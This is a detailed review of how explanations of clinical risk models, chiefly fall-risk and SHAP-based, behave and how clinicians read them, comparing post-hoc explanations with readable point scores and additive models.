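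The dispute is mostly about how readers use the explanation, and the defence is weaker there. Someone who sees a bar labelled "sedative +1.44" on a ward screen may ask what would happen without the sedative. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions directly, by changing the input and running the model again. This takes one extra prediction for a yes/no variable but can take many more for continuous variables. They calculate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect, with over 90% reliability, whether a model is sensitive to small changes in any of ten variables, assuming that its output cannot change too abruptly.

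### Conflicting explanations in intensive care

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) tested how clinicians react when explanations disagree. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them a prototype that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. For each of two patients, the clinicians saw explanations from two methods, each listing three factors. For one patient, the first method ranked the vital sign that had set off the alarm highest, and the second method did not list it. For the other patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

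The conflict did not trouble the participants much, as long as the alert was right. "The fact they don't agree is not [an issue]," said one senior doctor, who could think of many cases in which different evidence led to the same conclusion. Comments from six participants put accurate predictions ahead of accurate explanations. A senior nurse would take any alert seriously, even with a poor explanation, and work out the cause at the bedside. Three warned that ambiguous factors could confuse people.

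The researchers chose only correct alerts for the scenarios, so the interviews cannot show how clinicians would treat conflicting explanations of a false alarm, and most fall alerts are false alarms. None of the 14 participants had used an AI-driven tool at work. Staff also respond to an intensive care alert in much the same way whatever the reason, by examining the patient. But a fall explanation is supposed to help staff choose between, say, a medication review and help with walking, so a conflict between two lists could lead to different care.

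Twelve participants trusted a tool more when it matched their own thinking. One preferred a method because it fitted "my ground truth". In intensive care, clinicians have some basis for this judgement because the chart shows which vital sign triggered the alarm. No comparable record shows why a model predicts a fall, so a clinician may simply prefer the more familiar explanation.

### Checks before staff see the contributions

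*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) presents a 14-item checklist developed partly from the same Australian research. Developers using the checklist are expected to report, among other things, how certain and consistent the explanations are and whether they capture causes. It sets no pass marks for stability, so a hospital would have to decide beforehand how much variation it will accept.

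The easiest check is to explain a few hundred past patients again, with new random seeds and a new sample of reference patients, and count how often the top three reasons or their directions change. The next is to retrain the model. Brankovic and colleagues suggest doing this on repeated samples of, for example, 70% of the data, or with different seeds, and calculating a confidence interval for each variable's importance. If correlated variables keep swapping ranks, the hospital can use the coalition formula to show them as one item, such as "needs help with daily activities".

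Staff will probably read each bar as showing how the prediction would change if the variable changed, so developers should test whether it does. They can flip a yes/no item, rerun the model and compare the direction of the change with the sign of the item's contribution. For measurements such as age, Günther and colleagues propose taking the 50 most similar patients, varying the value for each, and plotting the largest and smallest changes in prediction around the SHAP values. A wide band means that the plot does not show how the prediction responds, and the hospital should leave the plot out or note this limitation beside it.

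Brankovic and colleagues also recommend comparing the main contributors in correct and incorrect predictions. In a fall model, a reason such as "gait assessment documented" that dominates the false alerts would point to a problem with the data. Their suggestion to combine several explanation methods by voting or weighted sums is less convincing, because SHAP and LIME measure different quantities and a blend measures neither. Averaging SHAP values over retrained models works better if the hospital also averages those models' predictions. Because Shapley values add up across models, the averaged contributions are then exactly those of the combined model, as long as the units and reference group stay the same.

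A hospital that buys its model may not be able to retrain it, and would then have to ask the supplier for these results. The EU's AI Act should help from August 2028, when it will require suppliers of high-risk AI built into regulated products, which can include medical devices, to give users the information they need to interpret its output.

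## Scores and models that can be read directly

Developers need those checks because a SHAP value is calculated separately, after the model has made its prediction. They could avoid the problem by using a model simple enough that staff can read the explanation from the model itself. The checklists on hospital wards already work this way. If a patient scores 9 on the Johns Hopkins tool, with 2 points for an unsteady gait, 5 for taking two high-risk drugs and 2 for incontinence, staff can see how much each factor added to the score.

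A readable model can be a point score like this one, a regression whose weights must follow rules set by clinicians, or a set of curves, one per variable, whose heights the program adds up.

### The argument for readable models

The best-known argument for scores and models that can be read directly comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Her *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) uses "black box" for a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that a company keeps secret. An explanation that reproduced such a model perfectly would be the model itself, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matches the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and the reader cannot tell which.

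A simple model fitted to another model's scores can also match them for the wrong reasons. Journalists fitted one to scores from COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to predict reoffending. Their model included race, and they concluded that COMPAS depended on it. Rudin points out that COMPAS may not use race, and that its scores may be related to race only because race is correlated with age and criminal history.

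This criticism fits LIME better than SHAP, since LIME fits a substitute model, while SHAP divides the real prediction among the variables. But SHAP values leave out so much that two models can have the same values for a patient and respond quite differently when that patient's data change.

Rudin also gives practical reasons for using models that can be read directly. A nurse may know something that is not in the record, such as that a patient refuses to use the call bell. The nurse can see that a point score has no item for this and allow for it, but cannot easily tell whether a black box has already counted it through another variable. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers, and if staff get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of forms will contain an error, compared with 17% for an 18-item form.

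Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for data whose columns have a clear meaning. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' predictive performance differed by at most 1%, and most of the improvement came from reading the models and then correcting the data. Three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted reoffending about as well as the COMPAS risk score on records from one Florida county.

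Rudin concedes that good readable models take more work to build. One approach is to search for the model $f$ that minimises

$$\text{share of cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{size}(f)$$

where the size is, for example, the number of items. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra item has to cut the error by at least one percentage point. For falls, developers have to give the fallers more weight, because a model with no items at all misclassifies only about 1% of patients.

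### New weights for an old checklist

Ganjkhanloo and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on records from 54,207 admissions to the three Johns Hopkins hospitals. They kept the checklist's 18 items and its cut-offs of 6 and 13, and recalculated only the points. No item could lower the score, and within the age, drug and equipment items, a more serious level could not get fewer points than a milder one.

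They chose the weights that maximise

$$\tfrac12L_{6}+\tfrac12L_{13},\qquad L_T=\sum_i w_i\Big[y_i(s_i-T)-\ln\big(1+e^{\,s_i-T}\big)\Big]$$

Here $s_i$ is the patient's total score, and $y_i$ is 1 for a high-risk patient and 0 for a low-risk one. The weight $w_i$ makes the two groups count equally. $L_T$ is the quantity a logistic regression maximises, with the score minus $T$ in place of the log-odds. Using both cut-offs pushes the scores of high-risk patients above 13 and those of low-risk patients below 6.

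| Item | Old points | New points |
|---|---|---|
| Needs assistance to move | 2 | 6.5 |
| Unsteady gait | 2 | 3.8 |
| Altered awareness of surroundings | 1 | 4.0 |
| Impulsive | 2 | 4.0 |
| Incontinence | 2 | 2.9 |
| One, two, or three or more pieces of equipment | 1, 2, 3 | 1.8, 2.7, 3.1 |
| Aged 60–69, 70–79, 80 or over | 1, 2, 3 | 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 |
| One high-risk drug | 3 | 2.0 |
| Two or more high-risk drugs | 5 | 2.4 |
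| Sedation for a procedure in the past 24 hours | 7 | 2.4 |
| Fall in the past six months | 5 | 0 |

The new weights raised the old score's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.90. Adding 22 variables from the electronic record raised it to 0.91, while XGBoost reached 0.94 with the same variables.

Some of the new weights depend on the rules as well as the data. The weight for a previous fall is zero, but it would probably have been negative if negative weights had been allowed. Sedation and "two or more drugs" both have 2.4 points, which suggests that the rules also kept sedation from having fewer.

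### What "high risk" meant

A clinician would probably object that a previous fall is one of the best-known warning signs. The explanation is in the labels. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues did not fit the weights to falls, because successful precautions can keep a high-risk patient from falling and so hide the risk. Instead, clinical experts picked 12 "targeted" precautions from the 30 that nurses can record. These take too many resources to give to every patient, and include bed alarms, constant observation and a physiotherapy consultation.

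A patient counted as high-risk after receiving at least six targeted measures per three-day window over a stretch of at least half the stay, and as low-risk after receiving no more than one. The researchers left out most patients in between, but moved 108 of them to the high-risk group because their precautions matched those of patients who were about to fall. This gave 13,941 high-risk and 20,208 low-risk patients. (The paper's abstract has the two numbers the wrong way round.)

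Of the high-risk patients, 221 (1.6%) fell, compared with 108 (0.5%) of the low-risk patients. So the label carries some information about falling, but more than 98% of patients labelled high-risk did not fall.

The weights therefore reflect nursing practice at least as much as falling. Several of the 12 measures respond directly to items on the checklist. Nurses reorient confused patients, put incontinent patients on a toileting schedule and call a physiotherapist for those who need help to move, and the points for all of these problems went up. The zero for fall history means that, among patients alike on the other items, those with a previous fall did not receive more of the targeted measures. That might be worth raising with the nurses, but it does not show that a previous fall is unrelated to the risk of falling.

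*Joint Score-Threshold Optimization for Interpretable Risk Assessment* (Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same hospitals and checklist, defined high-risk patients as those who actually fell. Its score gave altered awareness 13 points, a previous fall 1 and equipment none. These weights also have a problem, because the low-risk group contained only patients who had received no targeted measures. The study left out the 38,643 admissions, 82% of the total, in which patients received such measures and did not fall. The score therefore separates patients who fell from those nurses were least worried about, which is easier than identifying likely fallers among all the patients on a ward.

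The 2026 paper also shows how its scores sorted the 498 patients who fell, regardless of their label. The counts below are totals across its three groups.

| | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fallers rated high-risk | 183 of 498 | 244 of 498 |
| Other patients rated high-risk | 7,115 of 53,709 | 12,429 of 53,709 |
| Share of those rated high-risk who fell | 2.5% | 1.9% |

The new weights caught 61 more fallers and flagged 5,314 more patients who did not fall, or 87 for each additional faller. If the hospitals had kept the old weights and added moderate-risk patients at random until they had flagged the same number of patients, they would have caught about 234 fallers, nearly as many as the 244 caught with the new weights. At the lower cut-off of 6, the old weights caught 460 fallers and the new ones caught 457, with about 2% fewer false alarms. The higher AUROC therefore seems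 to come mostly from predicting precautions better, and there is little sign that the new score is better at finding the patients who fall.

Ganjkhanloo and colleagues estimate that the version with extra variables could protect another 35 high-risk patients a week in a 500-bed hospital. But nearly all of these patients were labelled high-risk because they were already receiving the targeted measures.

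### Moving the line between high and low risk

The researchers set the requirement of six measures by judgement, so they repeated the analysis with every number from four to eight. The high-risk group shrank from 20,527 patients to 9,507 as the requirement rose.

In XGBoost, "needs assistance to move" accounted for 11% to 35% of the total SHAP value, and a separate mobility score accounted for 5% to 23%. In the readable score, altered awareness changed most, from 5.3% to 8.2% of the sum of the weights.

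The two mobility variables overlap, and XGBoost shifted importance from one to the other as the high-risk group grew. Correlated variables usually cause this kind of instability in gradient boosting. The comparison somewhat favors the readable score, though, because an item's share of the SHAP values depends on how many patients have the item, while its share of the weights does not. The rules also limit how far the weights can move, since a weight held at zero cannot fall further.

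The readable score was stable only when changes to the label were small. In the other study, when the label changed from precautions to falls, the points for three or more pieces of equipment dropped from 3.1 to 0.

### One curve for each variable

A point score gives everyone in an age band the same points. A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots$$

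Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a common modern version that builds its curves from many small decision trees, working on one variable at a time. Developers can also add terms for pairs of variables and draw them as heat maps. In the earlier example of a patient with a 15% risk, SHAP split the joint effect of transfer help and the sedative between the two variables, while a pair term would show it separately.

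The program shifts each curve so that it averages zero over the training patients. In a model without pair terms, the curve's height at a patient's value then equals that variable's marginal SHAP value in log-odds, with the training patients as the reference group.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) fitted an additive model to 14,199 patients with pneumonia, 10.9% of whom died. The curve for age is flat at −0.27 up to about 50, crosses zero at 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. If the other terms add to zero, the predicted risk of death is about 8.5% for a 40-year-old and 14.7% for an 86-year-old.

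### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, an American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat those at low risk as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate program generated if-then rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

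In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. If a hospital had used the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the care that lowered these patients' death rate.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks contained the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they could not find out what other errors the networks contained. For example, if pregnant women had also received more aggressive treatment, the network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers decided to use only readable models such as logistic regression, and accepted the lower accuracy.

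When Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model, it again gave asthma a negative value, which was visible in the graphs. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed protective, probably for the same reason. The graph for heart rate had a strange shape because the data contained no values between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently treated those as normal and entered them as 0, along with the rates they never measured. Nobody could have found these problems from the AUROC, which was 0.857 for the additive model with pairs, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression.

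SHAP would probably have revealed the asthma pattern too, because a summary plot for the random forest should show patients with asthma on the low-risk side. *GAM Changer* (2021) describes another odd pattern in these data, a sudden jump in predicted risk between the ages of 86 and 87. The random forest and XGBoost models also had this jump, but it was harder to detect in them.

The clearer advantage of the additive model is that developers can repair it by setting the asthma term to zero and leaving the other terms unchanged. A random forest has no single place to make that change. Developers could retrain it without the asthma variable, but it might then learn some of the same pattern from chronic lung disease.

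Setting the asthma term to zero is still a guess. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) calls this a conservative edit, since asthma arguably ought to raise the risk. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding a missing variable that is closely correlated with asthma, after which asthma would probably appear harmful. But if that variable is the care patients received, nobody knows its value when the prediction is made.

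Similarly, a nurse who reads the list of points in the Johns Hopkins score will question the zero for fall history at once. The SHAP values for fall history in the two XGBoost models were also close to zero (0.002 and 0.008), but they are much easier to overlook among dozens of other small numbers.

Additive models can also show where medical practice changes abruptly. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* applies them to the round-number thresholds at which doctors change a patient's treatment. It builds the curves from trees because smooth curves can miss sudden jumps. Caruana and colleagues also found that smooth curves lost detail and were barely more accurate than logistic regression.

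### The cost in accuracy

Whether readable models predict worse depends on the comparison. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 carefully chosen datasets. The EBM had an average rank of 20.6, against 9.9 for the gradient boosting program LightGBM (lower is better, and the ranking includes several versions of each model). Ranks do not show how large the differences in accuracy were, but this is evidence against calling the trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth.

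Other results are more favourable. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), the EBM ranked above XGBoost on a collection of datasets with numerical outcomes. In *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues tested an additive model with pairwise interactions on 120 datasets with yes/no outcomes, and it ranked 7th of 32 models.

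They also removed a region of the data from training and tested the models on that region, which imitates using a model on patients unlike those in its training data. The additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of 22 datasets. The datasets had only numerical variables and outcomes, so the result may not hold for fall records.

There is little evidence on how much accuracy readable models lose when predicting falls. At Johns Hopkins, using a readable model lowered AUROC by 0.03, but the models predicted precautions rather than falls. At Nippon Medical School, logistic regression had a much lower AUPRC than CatBoost, but the study did not test an additive model, which might have narrowed the gap.

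Accurate additive models can also have too many terms to read. Dimitriadis and colleagues used every possible pair of variables, and a fall model with 30 variables built the same way would have 435 heat maps. Caruana and colleagues fitted a model of hospital readmission that was as accurate as boosted trees but had more than 4,000 terms, so they could present only the six largest for each of three patients. Such a list is exact, but a nurse would find it no easier to use than a list of SHAP values.

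Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pair terms in common additive models are often too irregular for practitioners to interpret or to check against what they know. Koike instead restricts each pair term to a simple hill-like shape. On six datasets, this model was about as accurate as additive models without pair terms and nearly as accurate as those with them.

### When several readable models fit equally well

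Correlated variables also make these models harder to interpret. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, simulated an outcome that depended directly on three of seven variables. One of the three was almost exactly the square of a fourth variable, which had no direct effect. An additive model with the correct three had an average error of 0.528, and replacing the squared variable with the fourth one raised the error to 0.539. Random noise alone accounted for 0.5, so the two models were nearly equally good, but a reader would draw different conclusions from them about which variables matter.

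Help to stand and help to use the toilet overlap in the earlier fall models, so two additive models could likewise credit different ones. Both models would still be readable and show their own calculations correctly. Caruana and colleagues similarly warn that a model's curves can change when developers add or remove correlated variables and refit it.

Rudin's argument still holds, because it is about how a model works, not how the world works. But people may confuse the two when a model is readable, since a smooth curve labelled "age" looks like a medical finding. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving experts several equally accurate models. That would help a hospital choose a model, but the ward screen can show only one explanation at a time, so someone still has to decide which one the nurses see.

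## What clinicians are shown and what they understand

Developers turn a model's contributions into a screen display before nurses see them. For the patient with a 15% predicted risk of falling, the contributions are 7.33 percentage points for needing help with transfers, 3.83 for taking a sedative and 1.83 for being over 80. Developers could display these numbers in many forms.

| Format | What the screen might show |
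|---|---|
| Bar or waterfall chart | Bars of 7, 4 and 2 points between 2% and 15% |
| Ranked list | Transfer help, sedative, age over 80 |
| Sentence | "Needing help with transfers adds 7 points to the predicted risk." |
| What-if statement | "With no sedative on record, the predicted risk would be 6%." |
| Rule | "Transfer help plus a sedative: high risk." |
| Text written by a language model | A paragraph that combines the contributions with facts from the record |
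| Group profile | "This patient matches the mobility profile." |

Every format leaves out some information. The ranked list omits the sizes, and the profile omits the sedative. The chart and the what-if statement also give the sedative different values, 4 points and 9 points, and a nurse who saw both would probably think one was a mistake.

### Charts, lists and paragraphs

*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of hospital staff's views on such displays. Staff mostly wanted less on the screen. They asked for reasons ordered by how much risk each adds, with similar items grouped and tiny contributions hidden until someone clicks. They also preferred whole percentages, since a figure like 58.6% suggests a precision the model may not have.

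Negative percentages, and percentages that did not add up to 100, confused some clinicians. SHAP values in percentage points usually include negative numbers and do not add up to 100. For this patient they add up to 13.

The information shown beside an explanation also affects how clinicians interpret it. In one of the 16 studies, doctors saw a severity score for a chest X-ray beside the patient's vital signs and blood results, and wrongly assumed that the score was based on them too. A nurse who sees "Parkinson's disease" next to a fall alert could likewise assume that the model took the diagnosis into account.

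Some clinicians in the review by Van Dort and colleagues preferred tables and graphs to paragraphs, but the five who rated seven formats in *CHiRPE* (2026), a system that analyses clinical text, preferred written summaries. On a seven-point scale for how well each format matched their own understanding of symptoms, charts of individual words scored 2.0, bar charts of symptoms 4.2, a written narrative 5.8, and a graph with a narrative 6.0. Much of the improvement came from grouping words into symptoms, even without a narrative. That supports grouping related items on a fall screen too, although five raters are very few.

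Developers now often have a language model write the text. In a typical arrangement, described in *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, the language model combines the SHAP values, the patient's details and statistics for the whole group of patients into a narrative. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), lay readers said that such text made SHAP charts much easier to understand. Experts noticed little difference between generic and tailored text and cared more about brevity.

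Fluent text can present a variable's contribution to the prediction as a cause of falls. "The sedative is raising this patient's risk of falling" sounds like a natural rewording of "the sedative adds 4 points to the prediction", but it is a claim about the drug, not the model. A language model could also supply a plausible reason that played no part in the prediction, much as the Osaka experts found reasons why gynaecology patients should fall more often. Developers can automatically check that every item in the text has a matching SHAP value with the same sign, but causal wording is harder to catch.

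### Nine profiles from the Charité

Schulte-Althoff and colleagues used the contributions to sort patients into types. They calculated SHAP values for a random sample of 3,016 patients who had fallen and whom their model had correctly flagged, then used K-means clustering to divide them into nine groups based on those values. K-means starts with nine centres, assigns each patient to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its patients, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

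The program assigns a new patient by measuring the distance to each centre. Suppose there were only two profiles. In "mobility", the typical contributions of transfer help, a sedative and old age are 8, 1 and 2 points, and in "medication" they are 2, 7 and 2. The distance from the example patient to the mobility profile is

$$\sqrt{(7.33-8)^2+(3.83-1)^2+(1.83-2)^2}=2.9$$

and the distance to the medication profile is 6.2, so the patient goes into the mobility group. If even the nearest centre is unusually far away, the program leaves the patient unassigned. At the Charité it could assign 93% of the patients with an alert.

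The researchers then applied the nine profiles to the 9,139 test patients whose predicted risk was at least 8%. For each profile, they listed topics from the World Falls Guidelines, an international set of recommendations, for staff to review. The table shows five of the nine profiles.

| Profile | Patients | Fell | Average predicted risk | Main contributions | Suggested review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
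| C1, rehabilitation | 1,466 | 13.8% | 14.6% | Physiotherapy, CT scan, complex treatment | Mobility, transfers, daily activities |
| C8, cancer treatment | 1,394 | 13.6% | 15.2% | Complex treatment, CT scan, radiotherapy or chemotherapy | Fatigue, nerve damage, pain, nutrition |
| C5, previous falls and circulation | 760 | 12.5% | 17.0% | CT scan, ward-movement marker, previous fall | Fall history, blood pressure on standing |
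| C7, mental health | 657 | 15.4% | 18.4% | Mental or behavioural disorder, extra care information | Alcohol and drug use, behavioural therapy, exercise |
| C4, ward movement and CT | 140 | 45.0% | 36.6% | Ward-movement marker, CT scan, extra care information | Joint review by several professions |

The share of patients who fell ranged from 12.5% to 45.0% across the nine profiles, a gap of 32.5 points. When the researchers grouped the patients by their raw data instead, using five other clustering methods, the widest gap was 11.1 points. They conclude that clustering the explanations separates patients better.

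Most of the extra spread comes from two small profiles, C4 and one of 113 patients, 24.8% of whom fell. In the other seven profiles, which contain 97% of the patients, the fall rate ranged only from 12.5% to 18.8%. The comparison also left out any group with fewer than 1% of the patients, which removed small groups from the raw-data methods but none from the SHAP method. One raw-data method lost 170 patients as a result, 61 of whom (36%) had fallen.

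Some separation was bound to appear, because patients with large positive contributions have high predictions and so tend to be grouped together. A hospital that only wants to find the patients most likely to fall can raise the alert threshold instead, since 81% of patients with a predicted risk above 50% fell.

The case for the profiles therefore depends on whether they lead staff to different checks. Schulte-Althoff and colleagues give C1 and C8 as their example. The two groups have almost the same predicted risk and the same fall rate, so a risk score alone could not distinguish them. The profiles would prompt a nurse to look at mobility and rehabilitation in C1, and at fatigue, nerve damage and other effects of treatment in C8.

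The full lists overlap a good deal, however. Both C1 and C8 include transfers, nutrition, exercise or physiotherapy, and a medication review, and all nine profiles include mobility, balance or walking in some form. A nurse would also know without the model that a patient is having chemotherapy. In C1, the strongest contribution comes from physiotherapy that staff have already ordered, so the prompt may suggest a mobility review that is already under way. CT scans, which nurses cannot act on, are among the main contributions in seven of the nine profiles.

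The researchers' sample alert looks more useful than this. It lists age 85, recent surgery and sedatives as raising the risk and independent mobility as lowering it, then matches the patient to C1. But none of those four items is among the main contributions in C1. A real alert for that profile would more likely mention physiotherapy and a CT scan.

Schulte-Althoff and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They chose nine groups for practical reasons, although seven were more stable when they repeated the clustering on resampled patients, and eight separated the fall rates about as well. The silhouette score was 0.155, where values near 1 indicate clearly separate groups and values near 0 indicate overlapping ones. They also warn that main contributors such as age, previous falls and cancer treatment are not treatment targets. They did not test whether staff who get these prompts prevent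 more falls.

### Which explanations clinicians like

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. Each participant saw three explanations of one prediction that a patient's heart failure was about to get worse. One was a SHAP bar chart. Another was a table of three counterfactuals, each giving altered laboratory results and the risk the model would then predict. The third was an anchor, a rule that the model will predict a high risk if two of the laboratory results have certain values.

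Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first and liked being able to read its bars at a glance. Two chose the anchor and one the counterfactuals. Ten thought they learned nothing new from the anchor, and several objected that its range of 67% to 100% was too wide to help them decide which patient to see first.

Ten participants also said that the SHAP chart agreed with their own judgement. Its top item was NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain that any cardiologist would expect, and two senior cardiologists had checked beforehand that the case and its explanations were plausible. The interviews therefore cannot show whether staff liked the format or liked that the chart agreed with them. Everyone saw only one example of each method, after a short introduction.

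Seven of the clinicians were unsure at some point about the SHAP display, for example about what a SHAP value is. Six mistook the three rows of the counterfactual table for the patient's results over time. That mistake could be dangerous on a ward, because a row with better results and a lower risk would look like a recovery.

Haas and colleagues suggest showing the SHAP chart by default and the counterfactuals on request. Eight participants wanted some combination of this kind. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), a study of risk in pregnancy, 14 clinicians in Bangladesh also preferred rules and SHAP together in 30 of 42 responses.

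Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked five emergency doctors and five infectious disease specialists in Pavia to judge ten cases each, in which a model had predicted whether a COVID-19 patient needed to go into hospital. The clinicians saw a SHAP chart, a small decision tree fitted to similar patients, and a Bayesian network, a readable model of how variables depend on one another. They chose SHAP as the most suitable in 58% of the cases. The infectious disease specialists chose it in 72%, but the emergency doctors in only 44%, partly because the tree resembled the flowcharts they already used. Two clinicians who thought aloud while working spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP chart and more than 30 on a tree.

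For each explanation, the clinicians rated whether it was intuitively understandable and whether it helped them make a proper decision. The two ratings tended to rise and fall together. Bergomi and colleagues deliberately chose cases so that half of the predictions were wrong, yet the clinicians agreed with 86% of all the predictions. Even if they agreed with every correct prediction, they must have agreed with at least 72% of the wrong ones. "Wrong" here means different from what the hospital did, so some of these were borderline cases. Nobody recorded the clinicians' opinions before they saw the predictions, so it is unclear whether the explanations persuaded them. But their ratings are poor evidence that they could use the explanations to spot a mistake.

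These results seem to conflict with those of Van Dort and colleagues, who found that staff had trouble with SHAP in four of the five studies that described its use. Differences in the plots and the preparation may explain this. Haas and colleagues showed clinicians a bar chart of seven laboratory values after an introduction, and the clinicians in Pavia had watched a training video. In the review by Van Dort and colleagues, one clinician said a plot had "too many dots", and another, shown changing SHAP values, said "I am not a mathematician". A hospital that introduces SHAP without training should probably expect similar difficulties.

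### Testing whether they understand

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, asked people how well they understood an explanation and then tested them on it. They used QCancer, a British algorithm that estimates cancer risk, and described invented patients to 94 members of the public and 69 medical students.

They compared SHAP with occlusion, which is easier to describe. Occlusion changes one variable to a reference value, leaves the others as they are and reports how much the prediction changes. Its contributions do not add up to the predicted risk. One invented patient, a 65-year-old smoker, had a predicted risk of 31.9%. Changing "difficulty swallowing" to "no" would cut it by 30.8 points, and changing her age to 40 would cut it by 28.7. With indigestion, smoking and loss of appetite included, the five reductions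 total about 111 points, because the factors increase one another's effect.

Everyone saw SHAP as a chart. Half of each group also saw occlusion as a chart, and the other half saw it as a list of sentences. After each case, participants rated their understanding from 0 to 10. On the next page, they chose the meaning of the percentages from four descriptions, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The percentages in the last two rows are converted from the researchers' estimated odds.

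| | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Rated understanding, SHAP chart | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Rated understanding, occlusion chart | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Rated understanding, occlusion text | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Chose the correct meaning, SHAP | 32% | 24% |
| Chose the correct meaning, occlusion | 24% | 39% |

Only the medical students, at 39% correct, did clearly better than guessing. Most participants could find the most important factor, which had the longest bar, but did not know what the bar's length meant. 72% of the public and 86% of the students identified the most important factor correctly in at least three of their four cases.

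The test question about SHAP was rather harsh. Its correct answer was a vague phrase about "representative importance", while one of the wrong answers was close to how many people who use SHAP would describe it, as the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature. The poor result for occlusion can't be blamed on the wording, because the page with the explanation had given the correct meaning in almost the same words. Medical students are not experienced clinicians, but there is little reason to assume that a busy nurse would do better.

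In the ratings, by contrast, both groups said they understood occlusion better than SHAP and trusted it slightly more, by about 0.4 points out of 10. Among the individual formats, only the occlusion text differed clearly from the SHAP chart in rated understanding, and it was rated higher. Since nobody saw SHAP as text, the study cannot separate a preference for occlusion from a preference for sentences.

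Few studies test understanding. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of explanations for medical images, with a median of 10 clinicians each. Researchers measured understanding explicitly in 33 of them, and 25 of those found that explanations helped. But the review counts ratings of clarity together with comprehension tasks, so the total is little indication of how many clinicians passed a test. In one study that tested comprehension, what 27 ophthalmologists understood often differed from what they thought they understood. In another, 28 clinicians found explanations harder to understand as they became more detailed.

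Studies of models built on patient records often provide even less evidence of what clinicians understand. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians from one institution rated SHAP explanations on seven statements. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists rated reports that a language model had written from SHAP values, and 11 agreed that the reports increased their trust. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations of their rotas, but the researchers acknowledge they did not check whether the nurses interpreted them correctly.

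Another test of understanding is whether clinicians can recognise a model that behaves oddly. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, built two models of survival after prostate cancer treatment. Only one had to follow rules that clinicians had supplied, such as that survival must not improve as the cancer stage rises. In a randomised experiment, clinicians saw information on how each model had reached its prediction for a patient. The difference became more apparent to them as the two models diverged. This suggests that clinicians may notice large faults but miss small ones.

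A hospital could adapt this for falls with little effort. It could show nurses explanations for a few past patients, ask what the model would predict if one item changed, and compare their answers with the model's. It could also add a few explanations from a deliberately faulty model and count how many the nurses reject.

### Knowing what to do next

A clinician can understand an explanation and still have no use for it. In eight of the studies that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed, staff wanted information they could act on, and in several they asked to see the factors they could change. One staff member complained that nobody can do anything about a history of hypertension. Van Dort and colleagues note that developers had not designed most of the models for this purpose.

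If developers grant the request and list changeable items first, they encourage staff to treat each one as a cause. One cardiologist in the German interviews already planned to consider the SHAP chart when setting drug doses. Others saw the danger in the counterfactuals. One feared that a table in which higher haemoglobin lowers the predicted risk might lead someone to give an unnecessary transfusion. The same clinician pointed out that a sodium level of 155, another suggested change, would be "incompatible with life". Developers can rule out impossible values, but a possible change may still be unsafe. A prompt to review a drug is safer than a counterfactual because it does not predict what a change would do.

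Whether an explanation is useful also depends on who sees it. Researchers showed 13 clinicians in Austria, Germany and Italy a SHAP list from a planned tool for detecting cachexia, a dangerous loss of muscle and fat, in people with lung cancer. The list consisted of scan measurements, such as those of the pancreas, particular muscles and torso fat. Seven clinicians said they were familiar with these items, but further questioning showed that some knew them only by name. Ten said they could not use the list to judge whether the tool's alert was right. The two who could were both nuclear medicine specialists, who read the scans but do not usually treat the patients.

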